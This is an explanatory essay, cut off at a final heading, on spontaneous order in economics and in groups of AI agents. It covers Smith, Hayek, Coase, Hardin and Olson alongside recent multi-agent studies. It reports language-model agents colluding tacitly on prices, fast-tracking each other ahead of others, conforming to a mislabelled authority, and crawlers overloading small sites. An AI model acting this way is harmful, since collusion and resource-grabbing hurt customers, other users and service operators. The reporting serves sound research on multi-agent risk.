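# Harmful self-organisation and the problem of spontaneous order in human and artificial societies

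## Order that nobody planned, and when it does harm

Spontaneous order is a stable social pattern that results from many people's actions but from nobody's plan. Languages, market prices and footpaths are the usual examples. The political theorist Norman Barry, in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (1982), placed such patterns between things people design, such as a statutory code, and things that happen regardless of people, such as the weather. Economists from Adam Smith to Friedrich Hayek stressed how well unplanned patterns can serve everyone, but these patterns can also do lasting harm. Barry, who was largely sympathetic to Smith and Hayek, still granted that undesigned processes "may very well produce dead-ends". Now that software acts for people in large numbers, computer scientists as well as social theorists study when this happens, and they can run the same small artificial society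 many times and measure the harm.

The two fields share some terms. An agent is a person, firm or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A multi-agent system, such as a city or a group of trading programs, is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, where no single agent determines what the whole system does. Self-organisation occurs when local interactions form and maintain a pattern without central direction. Such a pattern is a harmful order if it damages the agents in it, the people they act for, or outsiders.

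### A lawn and a shared service

Footpaths are about the simplest case. Someone cuts across the grass and flattens it slightly, which makes the same route easier for the next person, and after enough people have walked it there is a path. When Michigan State University expanded its campus in the 1960s, it waited for students to wear their own paths across the lawns and then paved those.

*Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems* (Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár, 1997) describes trail formation with equations. In the model, footprints make ground more comfortable to walk on, up to a limit, and vegetation grows back. Each walker heads partly for the destination and partly for comfortable ground. Busy trails attract more walkers while neglected ones disappear, so routes to different places gradually merge into shared stretches.

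Wallace and Berdahl (2026), in *Trail systems self-organize through individual route optimization*, gave their simulated walkers more foresight. Each walker knows the whole terrain and takes the easiest route to its destination, given the state of the ground when it sets out. None of them tries to improve the network as a whole, yet the resulting networks were efficient. Among networks linking the same points, whenever one was easier to travel than another, it also used more trail. This compares the simulated networks only with each other, so it doesn't prove that no better network exists. Still, finding the shortest network for a set of points is a notoriously hard computational problem, and ten walkers did reasonably well without trying to solve it.

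Wallace and Berdahl also reran identical layouts with the walkers starting from different spots. Some layouts produced the same network every time. Others settled into one of several networks depending on small accidents early on, and these networks differed in efficiency. A walker on a less efficient network has no reason to break a new trail alone, because the trodden ground takes less effort to cross today.

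The software example comes from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share one online service that limits how many requests it will answer in a given time. An assistant can hold back so that the service stays available, or send requests as fast as possible for its own user. If too many do the latter, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to one another and cannot negotiate, and they act too quickly for users to approve each request. In a similar case that Willis and colleagues cite, AI companies' crawlers, which are programs that download web pages as training data, competed so aggressively for material on small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down.

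An important difference between the lawn and the service is that a walker makes the route easier for whoever comes next, while an assistant makes the service slower.

### Castelfranchi's problem

The designer of a multi-agent system controls how each agent works, what it pursues and how much it can see, but the result people care about is global. In *Engineering Social Order* (2000), the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi asked how local design, local interests and local views can produce global results that are desirable and fairly predictable. He considered this an old difficulty. Multi-agent systems were "simply meeting the problems of human society", including harmful self-organisation.

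In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put groups of language-model agents through 15 simulated situations. Sellers that had no way to make a deal with each other still came to keep prices high. In a queue for cheap computing time, two agents fast-tracked each other and left the rest waiting. Groups that had to reach a joint decision followed a member labelled as an authority, even when the evidence contradicted that member. Huang and colleagues concluded that agent groups "spontaneously reproduce familiar failure patterns from human societies".

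But they had mostly picked the situations with human failures in mind. A study of collusion and conformity can show that both occur among software agents, but it could easily miss a failure that has no human precedent. So the results support Castelfranchi on what many of the problems are, but give less support for the word "simply". Software agents, unlike people, can be near-copies of one another, and this causes some problems of its own.

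Castelfranchi used the word "order" in two senses that are easily confused. In the broad sense, an order is any pattern regular and stable enough to persist, whether the agents sustain it through their own actions or some of them arrange it deliberately. In the narrow sense, it is a pattern that serves the interests of the participants, a designer or an observer. A traffic jam that forms at the same junction every morning is an order in the broad sense but probably not in the narrow one. Castelfranchi also objected to treating social order as another word for cooperation. A cartel illustrates the problem, since its members cooperate at their customers' expense.

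An order can only be called good or bad for a particular group. A path that students wear across a lawn suits them and annoys the groundskeeper. Animal trails save effort, but as Wallace and Berdahl point out, they also change how often animals encounter predators and pathogens. In a small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models were already old and forty scenes are not many, but the argument hardly depends on the exact numbers. Each convention works well among drivers who share it, but the patient in the ambulance suffers when the two groups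 meet.

The formal theory leaves this choice of group open. Huang and colleagues define a multi-agent system by its agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, how actions change the state, what each agent can observe, who can send messages to whom, and a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) for each agent. The objective for the whole system is a separate function that somebody has to supply. Willis and colleagues use the sum of all the players' payoffs, which is a reasonable measure of the players' welfare but leaves out the company that runs the service and everyone else outside the game.

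### The public goods game

Why might every assistant push, when all of them would be better off holding back? The standard model is the public goods game. Each of *n* agents has one unit, which it can keep or put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor *k*, and all *n* agents then share it equally, including those that put nothing in. With *n*<sub>c</sub> standing for the number of contributors, each agent receives

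$$\text{payoff} = n_c \times \frac{k}{n}, \quad \text{plus } 1 \text{ if it did not contribute.}$$

In the shared service, agents contribute by holding back, and the pot they share is the service's availability. Willis and colleagues set *k* at 2. With four agents, the payoffs are as follows.

| Other agents that contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
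| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If all four contribute, each gets 2. If one withholds, it gets 2.5 and the other three get 1.5. If nobody contributes, each gets 1. Withholding earns half a unit more than contributing, whatever the others do, because a contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back only *k*/*n*, or 0.5, as its share of what that unit produced.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent could do better by changing only its own action. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may choose at random among their actions. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. In the public goods game, the only equilibrium is for all four agents to withhold their contributions. An agent that contributes alone sees its payoff fall from 1 to 0.5, so it has no reason to start,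 even though all four would double their payoffs if they all contributed.

This makes the game a social dilemma. In *Social Dilemmas* (1980), the psychologist Robyn Dawes defined the term as a situation in which each individual gets more from the uncooperative choice whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none does. Dawes had in mind choices such as polluting one's neighbours or using all the energy available. In the public goods game, both conditions hold whenever *k* lies between 1 and *n*. Everyone does better when all contribute than when none do because *k* is above 1, but each player gets back only part of its own contribution because *k* is below *n*.

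The problem gets worse in larger groups. With 64 agents and *k* still at 2, a contributor gets back 2/64, or about 0.03, of what it gives. Each agent still ends up with 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if everyone withholds, so the gain from cooperating is unchanged. But a lone defector now gets 2.97 instead of 2, and each of the other 63 loses only 0.03, an amount they might not notice. More than 32 of the 64 have to contribute before a contributor does better than it would if everyone withheld.

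Unlike this formula, a real service may run smoothly up to some load and then fail abruptly. For such cases Willis and colleagues use another game, in which everyone receives a benefit of 2 if at least half the group contributes and no benefit otherwise. Contributing still costs 1. They call this a social dilemma too, but it lacks Dawes's first property, because when exactly half contribute, a contributor that pulls out saves 1 but loses 2. The game therefore has a good equilibrium as well as a bad one, but to reach the good one the group has to settle who contributes, since non-contributors end up with more. If either game is repeated over many rounds, an agent can base its next move on how many others contributed last time, which may give the others a reason to contribute that they lack in a single round.

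### Three ways for an order to do harm

The group that withholds is in a *bad equilibrium*, where every agent does the best it can given what the others do, but the result is poor for all of them. Better reasoning by any one agent does not help, because each has already found its best reply. Bad equilibria can also occur without a social dilemma. The inefficient trail network is one, although nobody in it is tempted to exploit anyone else.

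In a *correlated error*, agents could gain by changing what they do, but do not. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 language-model agents repeatedly choose between two identical roads, once a day. A road takes 20 minutes, plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters on it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip and no one gains by switching. Each day the agents received a tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before, with a warning that other drivers might follow the same tip. Nearly all of them avoided the road named in the tip. At a split of 47 to 3, the trip on the crowded road takes 95 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would need 26. Almost none switched, and the pattern held for 100 rounds. Ezaki and colleagues state that this is not a Nash equilibrium.

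The agents used the same model, read the same message and drew the same conclusion. This is correlated choice, in which many agents make the same choice because they share a model, an instruction or a signal. Only one agent, or a few, can save 69 minutes by switching roads. If all 47 switched on the same morning, the other road would hold all 50 and the trip would take 100 minutes. So making each agent cleverer in the same way might not solve the problem.

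The same researchers found a clearer example with computing jobs, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Nine agents each had one last chance to submit a job to either of two servers, a larger one with room for six jobs and a smaller one with room for two. They had just learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. In all 24 runs of one set-up, which used Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent chose the larger server, so six jobs finished and the smaller server went unused. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success, but any agent that alone chose the smaller server would have been certain to succeed. If seven agents had chosen the larger server and two the smaller, eight jobs would have finished, all nine agents would have had better odds, and none could have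 gained by switching.

The third kind of harm comes from an *order that suits its members and hurts outsiders*. The clearest case is in the simulations by Huang and colleagues, where sellers collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement. This benefits the sellers but harms the buyers, whose only influence on the sellers' choices is whether they buy. Such a pattern may well be a Nash equilibrium, so this kind of harm can overlap with the other two. A bad equilibrium and a correlated error differ in whether an agent could gain by changing alone, while harm to outsiders is defined by who is hurt, and the same pattern can hurt both members and outsiders.

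Hammond and colleagues divide the field differently, by what the agents want and what everybody else wants from them. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different goals where someone could be made better off without making anyone worse off. Collusion is cooperation where others want competition. The withholding group falls under conflict and the sellers under collusion, but the crowded road does not fit any category well. It is not miscoordination, because the commuters do not share a goal; each wants a short trip for itself. On any single day it is not conflict either, because a more even split would slow down the three who have the empty road to themselves. Yet the commuters lose an average of half an hour each compared with the days when the agents got the tip without the warning. For patterns that nobody intended,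 asking whether an agent could gain by changing alone seems to sort the cases better. It also usefully separates agents that need different incentives from agents that need to stop thinking alike.

Planned attacks, such as someone directing a thousand programs to flood a website, are a separate subject from self-organisation. Hammond and colleagues do cover attacks, as a separate risk factor under security. They leave out any danger that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and faults of that kind are not self-organisation either. If a bug makes a crawler request one page for ever, repairing the crawler solves the problem. But the crawlers that brought down the code-hosting sites may each have worked exactly as their owners intended.

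## The case for leaving order to emerge

Defenders of spontaneous order claim that, under suitable general rules, patterns nobody planned usually serve people better than a plan would, because the planner would know too little. They can hold this view and still accept that crawlers bring down websites. The first people to argue for it were more cautious than their reputation suggests.

### Smith and Ferguson

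Adam Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" three times, as Wight noted in *The Treatment of Smith's Invisible Hand* (2006). In an essay on astronomy, it is the hand of Jupiter, which superstitious people blamed for thunder. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), it guides rich landlords, who grow far more food than they can eat and trade the surplus to the poor for trinkets. Food is therefore divided almost as if everyone owned an equal share of the land.

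The third and most famous use, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), is part of an argument against import restrictions. Smith observed that a merchant who can earn similar profits at home and abroad prefers to trade at home, where he can watch his goods and knows the people and the law. He also puts his capital where it will produce the most value, since his profit depends on it. Both habits raise the nation's output, "an end which was no part of his intention". Smith added that the merchant "frequently" does more for society this way than when he sets out to help it.

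Smith claimed only that the pursuit of profit frequently serves the public. A few pages later, he named merchants and manufacturers as the people who gain most from monopoly of the home market, and remarked that farmers, being dispersed, cannot combine against the public as easily. Whether the pursuit of profit serves or harms the public in these two passages depends on whether the merchants have to compete.

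Smith also argued that each person, "in his local situation", can judge much better than a statesman which use of his capital will pay. He noted that Scotland could use hothouses to produce very good wine at about thirty times the cost of importing it. A government that banned foreign wine would steer capital into that business.

Smith's contemporary Ferguson wrote the phrase that later writers adopted. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he said that nations come upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In one of his examples, the first man to claim a field for his heirs did not foresee that he was laying the foundation of civil law. The next example is harmful, because the first man to follow a leader did not foresee that he was setting a precedent for permanent subordination, which greedy people would use to take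 his possessions. AdamSmithWorks' introductory essay *Spontaneous Order in Adam Smith* (2018) uses the phrase to mean socially beneficial consequences, which is narrower than what Ferguson wrote.

The same essay retells the best-known account of a useful institution forming this way, the Austrian economist Carl Menger's nineteenth-century explanation of money. Under barter, a baker who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants bread. Some traders begin to hold goods that many other people want, even if they have no use for them, and so complete more exchanges and grow richer. Others copy them, which makes the same goods still easier to pass on, until one or two goods serve as money without anyone having set out to invent it. As with a footpath, each user makes money more useful to the next. Menger's account therefore explains why people end up with some form of money, but it doesn't show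 that they end up with the best one.

### Tin, and what its price tells people

Friedrich Hayek turned Smith's remark about the statesman into a theory. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind knew everybody's wants and every available resource and technique. No mind ever knows all this, because the relevant facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate people hold.

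Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that decisions also depend on facts such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change daily, and statistics omit them because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. He therefore concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

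That answer is incomplete, because the man on the spot knows little beyond his own surroundings. To fit his plans to everyone else's, he also needs some information about the rest of the economy. Hayek used the example of tin to show how little information this takes.

Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, so that tin becomes scarcer. The few people who know of the change bid for what is left, and the price rises. A manufacturer on another continent sees only that tin costs more, so he uses less of it or switches to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer and its price rises too, so its users also economise, and suppliers have a reason to produce more of both. Perhaps a handful of people know why tin became scarcer, but tens of thousands adjust to the shortage correctly without needing to know the cause.

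Hayek accepted that rigid prices carry information less well, and that the adjustments probably never reach the ideal state of economic theory. It was enough for him that people "move in the right direction" without anyone giving an order. He thought people had stumbled on prices and then built a civilisation that depended on them, and he rejected the idea that markets arose by some miracle as the system best suited to modern life.

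The argument would apply even if planners could calculate much faster than they did in 1945. Much of what the man on the spot knows occurs to him only when he has to make a choice, so a faster central computer would still lack data. This is less obviously true of software agents, because their records can easily be sent to a central computer, unlike a shipping agent's thirty years of experience. But the knowledge of what each user wants, and how badly, is still scattered among the users.

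If the mine poisons a river, the price of tin also won't reflect the damage to a manufacturer who buys it, unless someone can make the mine pay for the river. This is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and is not reflected in the price the actor faces. How well Hayek's price signal works therefore depends on the rules about who owns what.

### Rules that leave people to choose

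Those rules were a main subject of Hayek's later work. Wagner (2000), who applies them to computing in *Liberal Order for Software Agents?*, summarises them as rules that serve no particular purpose, are the same for everyone, and apply to an unknown number of people and cases. A law that drivers must stop at a red light is such a rule, but an instruction to take a lorry to Leeds is not, because it names a driver and a destination.

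The most important of these rules mark boundaries. Hayek held that people can act on their own knowledge without interfering with one another only if each knows which things are his to decide about. Barry quotes him as saying that a market coordinates people provided there is "a known delimitation of the sphere of control of each individual". The case for leaving order to emerge has therefore always assumed some rules. By this standard the shared online service is a poor example of a Hayekian order, since no assistant owns any share of its capacity.

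Property lets many people try different things, and in a market, profits and losses sort the good attempts from the bad. Other people copy what pays, and whoever keeps losing money has to stop. It is harder to explain where the rules themselves come from. Hayek again appealed to evolution, arguing that groups with better rules survive and grow. AdamSmithWorks calls this one of his most controversial claims and warns that it can lead to endorsing whatever has survived. Barry, too, found the spontaneous growth of a market much easier to explain than that of a legal system, because prices coordinate a market and law has no obvious equivalent. The argument for prices is therefore considerably stronger than the argument for letting the rules behind them evolve.

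### The first welfare theorem

Economists later proved a version of the invisible hand. An economy in which people own goods and trade them at market prices is in competitive equilibrium if everyone buys the best bundle they can afford, every firm maximises its profit, and supply equals demand for every good. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

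*Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs* (Quint, 2014) gives a short proof by contradiction. Let *p* be the equilibrium prices and *x*\* each person's equilibrium bundle. Suppose the economy could instead produce bundles *x*′ that make Bob better off and nobody worse off.

Bob already chose the best bundle he could afford, so his new one must cost more than his old one. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one. If it did, that person could have bought it and spent the change on something slightly better still. Adding everybody up gives

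$$\sum_i p \cdot x'_i > \sum_i p \cdot x^*_i.$$

If there are no firms, this is impossible, because both sets of bundles must come from the same stock of goods, which has only one value at given prices. If there are firms, the inequality means at least one of them could have earned more at the same prices by producing something else. But in equilibrium every firm already maximises its profit. So the bundles *x*′ cannot exist.

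The proof does not assume that people are alike or that technology is simple. It does assume that people take prices as given, which is reasonable when each is small relative to the market, and that there is always some small change they would prefer. It also assumes a complete set of markets, so that everything people care about has a publicly known price. According to the lecture notes *Advanced Microeconomics* (2025), these conditions can fail because of public goods, externalities, market power, or facts about a good that only some of the traders know. The notes also use the theorem for diagnosis, since any inefficiency in a market economy must come from a violation of one of the theorem's assumptions.

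The theorem has other limits. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient. The proof also doesn't show that an equilibrium exists. Quint gives an example with two consumers, each of whom starts with one unit of each of two goods. One wants the goods in equal amounts. The other wants as much as possible of a single good and doesn't mind which. At any positive prices, the first keeps both units while the second tries to swap all of one good for the other, so no prices balance supply and demand. Even where an equilibrium exists, the theorem gives no reason to expect traders to find it.

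Hayek considered equilibrium analysis a useful preliminary that "does not deal with the social process at all", because it assumes people already have the knowledge whose spread he wanted to explain. His argument is often confused with the theorem, which proves that a certain end state is efficient. Hayek described how people might move towards that state, but he did not prove anything about how close they get.

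### Traders with no intelligence

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how clever traders have to be for a market to allocate goods efficiently. They used a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer had a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. Gode and Sunder compared human traders with programs that named prices at random and learned nothing. Some programs could name any price within a wide range. Others could not bid above their value as buyers or ask less than their cost as sellers.

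Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total profit as a percentage of the maximum possible. Over five markets, the unrestricted programs averaged about 78%, while the restricted ones averaged almost 99%, roughly the same as the humans. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

This happens because the restriction keeps every price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, so no trade can destroy value. The traders with the most to gain also tend to trade first. A buyer with a value of 120 bids at random up to 120, while a buyer with a value of 60 never bids above 60, so the buyer who values the good more will usually have the higher bid.

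Gode and Sunder had also reported that prices moved towards the equilibrium level, but Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997) that this depended on the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen. The average price among random traders depends on where their bids and asks overlap. This happens to be near the equilibrium price when supply and demand mirror each other, but it can be well away from it when they don't. Programs with a simple learning rule, which adjusted their profit margins in response to recent bids and trades, did reach the equilibrium price in these lopsided markets.

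The efficiency result holds despite this objection, so a good set of trading rules can replace a lot of individual reasoning. But Hayek's argument depends on more than efficient trades within one auction. The manufacturer on another continent acts on the price, and if it is wrong he will use too much tin or too little. Getting the price right seems to take at least a little learning.

### Markets made of software

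If simple programs can trade well, a computer system might allocate its resources through trade. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed this in *Markets and Computation: Agoric Open Systems* (1988), taking the word "agoric" from the Greek for marketplace. Programs would own processor time and storage and sell them to one another, and a program that did useful work would earn enough to buy more. Miller and Drexler saw that software already had something like property rights, because programmers routinely encapsulate code so that other code can send it requests but cannot alter its data directly.

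Engineers then tried the idea on particular problems under the name of market-based control. Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater (1995) had temperature controllers in an office building bid against one another for cooled or heated air. In 1996, Miller and four colleagues published a design for an automated auction of capacity on a data network. In systems like these, one organisation usually owns all the traders and uses the market to divide up its resources.

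Wagner considered a more open setting, where agents with different owners meet on the internet. He observed that conventional software rules tell a program what to do, whereas Hayek's rules mostly forbid certain actions and leave the rest open. He thought two of Hayek's rules could apply to software. Under the exclusion principle, others need permission to use what an agent owns, and encryption can enforce this. Under the contract principle, agents choose their own trading partners and must keep their agreements.

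Wagner's main example is a program that guards a server and decides several thousand times a day whether to admit an unfamiliar visitor. It cannot predict how any single visitor will behave, but it learns from experience which types to refuse, while visitors learn which behaviour gets them in. If theft became the norm anyway, the servers' owners would stop producing information. Wagner would then adjust a general rule, for instance by raising the fine for copying, rather than hunt for individual culprits.

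The essay reports no experiment. Wagner expected externalities and overused commons wherever agents could not enforce exclusion, and he conceded that unpredictable agents might destabilise a whole system. He was still optimistic because he expected agents and rules to adapt to each other, and because predictions of capitalism's collapse had so far failed. He also quoted a remark about software traders from Miller's network auction, "they are not hurt, when they go broke", which is awkward for his case because a fine deters only an agent that has some reason to avoid losing money.

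The system in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) gets round this by deleting unsuccessful agents. It builds on the Hayek machine, which the computer scientist Eric Baum designed in the 1990s. All the agents run on the same language model, but each has its own instructions for when to step in and what to do, along with a fixed bid and a bank balance. At every step of a task, each agent uses its instructions to decide whether to enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. Any reward goes to the agent whose action earned it, which in most tasks is the last one to act.

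Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor then bids 5, a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, the executor receives 8 from the checker, and the checker collects the 10, so all three make a profit. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8. After enough wrong answers it goes bankrupt, and the executor loses its customer. Losses gradually spread back to the agents that caused the failure, without anyone having to work out which agents were at fault.

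Agents pay rent between tasks. The system removes those that run out of money and replaces them with revised versions or with variations on the richest agents. It sets a newcomer's bid slightly above its best rival's, which guarantees the newcomer one trial. An agent that bids more than its turn is worth goes broke, while one that bids less can be outbid. Qi and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the surviving bids approach the true value of acting.

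One experiment restricted each agent in a group, for example to very short answers or a single tool, and compared the group with one unrestricted agent running the same model.

| Test | Group, average run | Group, best run | Single unrestricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Questions on company filings | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |

Qi and colleagues report in their abstract that the economy outperformed stronger single agents on all five tasks they tried. In mathematics, only the best run did so. The average run did worse than the single agent, though still far better than the 15.9% that the same handicapped agents scored before any training. On the financial questions, the economy beat the single agent on average as well as in its best run.

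Qi and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed. On the financial questions, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without the auction, to 33.5% without copies of successful agents, and to 26.0% without replacements that learned from failed ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from copying and replacing agents, and the auction added comparatively little. The bids also never change once they are set. Qi and colleagues found that fixed bids worked better than several other schemes, in line with Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles. Hayek's tin market, by contrast, depends on the price moving.

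The experiment is good evidence that payments and bankruptcy can organise specialists without a manager. It is weaker evidence about conflicts of interest, because the agents have no users of their own and every reward comes from a task the researchers chose. Even in this setting, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a cartel can survive. Payments among its members cancel out, so bankruptcy removes it only if the group loses money in its dealings with others.

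### Missing rights and missing prices

When critics point to an unplanned order that does harm, defenders typically reply that something the theory requires is missing, usually a property right, a price or an enforceable rule, and that the remedy is to supply it. They argue that a planner who took over the decisions would still lack the knowledge to make them well.

The economist Ronald Coase gave the sharpest version of this reply in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose the extra cattle earn the rancher 100 and destroy crops worth 60. If the farmer has the right to keep them out, the rancher can offer, say, 80 for permission, and both gain. If the rancher has the right to let them roam, the farmer would pay at most 60 to stop them, which is less than the 100 the rancher would lose, so they still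 roam. With damage of 150, the cattle stay out under either rule. When the two can bargain, the law therefore affects who pays whom but not whether the cattle roam. Quint describes the first welfare theorem as roughly the same idea applied to competitive markets.

All this holds only if the rights are clear and bargaining costs very little, as Coase himself insisted. He argued that where bargaining is expensive, one has to compare real arrangements, including doing nothing, and that a real government also has costs and makes mistakes.

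In the shared service, even small bargaining costs can prevent a deal. Suppose the 64 assistants could negotiate. One that stops holding back gains 0.97, while the other 63 together lose about 1.97, so they could pay it to hold back and still come out ahead. But each of the 63 loses only about 0.03, so a deal isn't worth joining for any assistant that would have to spend more than that to arrange it, and each would prefer the others to pay.

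Defenders have a better solution, in which the service's owner charges for each request and raises the charge until the load fits the capacity. One posted price then replaces all the bargaining. The owner doesn't have to know whose request is urgent, because users reveal that by paying or waiting. A planner would have to ask, and every assistant would have a reason to say its own request was urgent. This is the most convincing form of Hayek's argument, though a price also favours users with more money, whose trivial requests can crowd out someone else's urgent ones.

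The reply works less well for the commuters who crowded onto one road, although any one of them could have saved time by switching alone. They lost that time themselves every day, so a missing price does not explain why they stayed. A defender could answer that the experiment had no filter, since no agent went bankrupt and none copied the three with the empty road. That may be right, but anyone can say of any harm, after the fact, that some institution was missing. The reply is worth little unless its defenders name the institution and say who would enforce it and at what cost.

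## The case that sensible individual choices can damage the group

Critics of spontaneous order think it is a mistake to start by looking for a missing institution. They argue that local rationality, which means choosing what best serves one's own goal given what one knows and what others are doing, produces good results for the group only under special conditions. In their strongest examples, the group does badly even though everyone in it reasons correctly.

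### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture "open to all". He took the example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who had wondered why cattle on common land were "so puny and stunted" (Econlib, *Tragedy of the Commons*). A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin counted as nearly +1. The animal also causes overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore gains by adding another animal, and they all keep doing so.

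Hardin gave no other figures, but suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and each animal is worth 220 minus the number of animals grazing there. The total value is highest with 110 animals, which are worth 110 each and 12,100 altogether. If every herdsman has 11 and one of them adds a twelfth, his herd rises in value from 1,210 to 1,308. He gains 98, while the other nine together lose 99. The others have the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals until each has 20, when a twenty-first would lower the value of a herdsman's own herd. The pasture then holds 200 animals worth only 20 each, and the total value has fallen to 4,000.

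With *N* herdsmen, the share of the best possible total that they end up with is

$$\frac{4N}{(N+1)^2}.$$

In a simple model of a shared pasture, two selfish herdsmen together keep 89% of the maximum possible profit, ten keep 33%, and 219 keep less than 2%. Hardin exaggerated when he wrote that the system compels each man to enlarge his herd "without limit". Even selfish herdsmen stop adding animals at some point, and it takes many of them to bring the pasture close to ruin.

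This result depends on open access, where anyone may add an animal without paying for the grass it takes from others. Selfishness doesn't explain it, since a single owner who cared only about money would stop at 110 animals. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many real commons that are not open access. The pasture also has to be full. Hardin thought a commons might work well for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept the herds small.

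Hardin's main subject was population. He used the pasture to argue against relying on the invisible hand to control it, though he granted that Smith had never said the hand always works, and he wanted society to restrict people's freedom to have children. His argument requires parents to pass much of the cost of a child on to others, which Hardin accepted and blamed on the welfare state. Birth rates have since fallen across most of the world, largely without the coercion he thought necessary, so parents evidently did not decide whether to have another child the way his herdsmen decided whether to add another animal.

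Hardin largely agreed with the defenders of markets about the pasture, because private property, or something like it, prevents overgrazing. He worried more about pollution, because nobody can easily fence air or flowing water, and he thought it would take laws or taxes to protect them. He added that ownership can even make pollution worse, since a factory owner who also owns the riverbank may feel entitled to muddy the water going past.

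### Olson and the size of the group

Groups can suffer when their members contribute too little, as well as when they take too much, as in overgrazing. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that everyone in a large group may agree on a goal and on how to reach it, yet have no self-interested reason to contribute. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest will act on it, much as one person acts on a private interest. Olson argued that in large groups this contradicts the assumption of self-interest that it supposedly follows from.

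Olson's condition is simple. Suppose something is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C*, and one member receives a fraction *F* of the benefit. That member gains by paying for it alone if

$$F > \frac{C}{V}.$$

If a flood wall costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to a village, anyone who receives more than a tenth of the benefit will build it without help. When the villagers benefit equally, someone in a village of nine would build it alone, but no one in a village of eleven would. In a village of 1,000, each person would gain only 1 from spending 100, so no one builds the wall, even though it is worth ten times its cost.

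This depends on non-exclusion, meaning that whoever builds the wall cannot stop the neighbours from benefiting. Group size matters because each member's share of the benefit is usually smaller in a larger group. If one landowner receives 15% of the benefit, he will build the wall however many neighbours he has, and they will pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The wall will still be too low, because the landowner will stop building when another metre would cost him more than his share of its benefit.

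Olson argued that in a large group nobody would notice if one villager refused to pay, so the villager needn't fear that others would follow his example. He also pointed out that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even when patriotism encouraged people to give. People who already pay taxes have little reason to donate as well, so this doesn't show what they would give if there were no taxes, but it does suggest that goodwill is an unreliable way to pay for an army.

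The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes this point with two cases. If the supply of a good is inadequate, one person's contribution won't make it adequate, and if it is already adequate, that person can enjoy the good without contributing. This leaves out the case in which one contribution makes the supply adequate, as can happen in the game where everyone benefits once half the group contributes. That will seldom happen in a group of thousands but may happen often in a group of four.

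Olson's first example of a group that fails to serve its own interest is a competitive industry. All the firms would like a higher price, but each gains by selling more, and together they push the price down. Olson calculated when a firm would gain by cutting its output, in a simple case without production costs. If a 1% cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4%, a firm gains by making that cut only if it has at least a quarter of the sales. With a thousand equal firms, a 0.1% cut in the industry's output would have to roughly double the price for the firm making it to gain.

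The same failure of collective action that leaves Olson's villagers flooded helps the customers of Smith's merchants, who serve the public because they cannot act together. This may be why Hayek did not treat Olson's book as an attack. He arranged for its German translation and wrote a foreword.

### The road that slows everyone down

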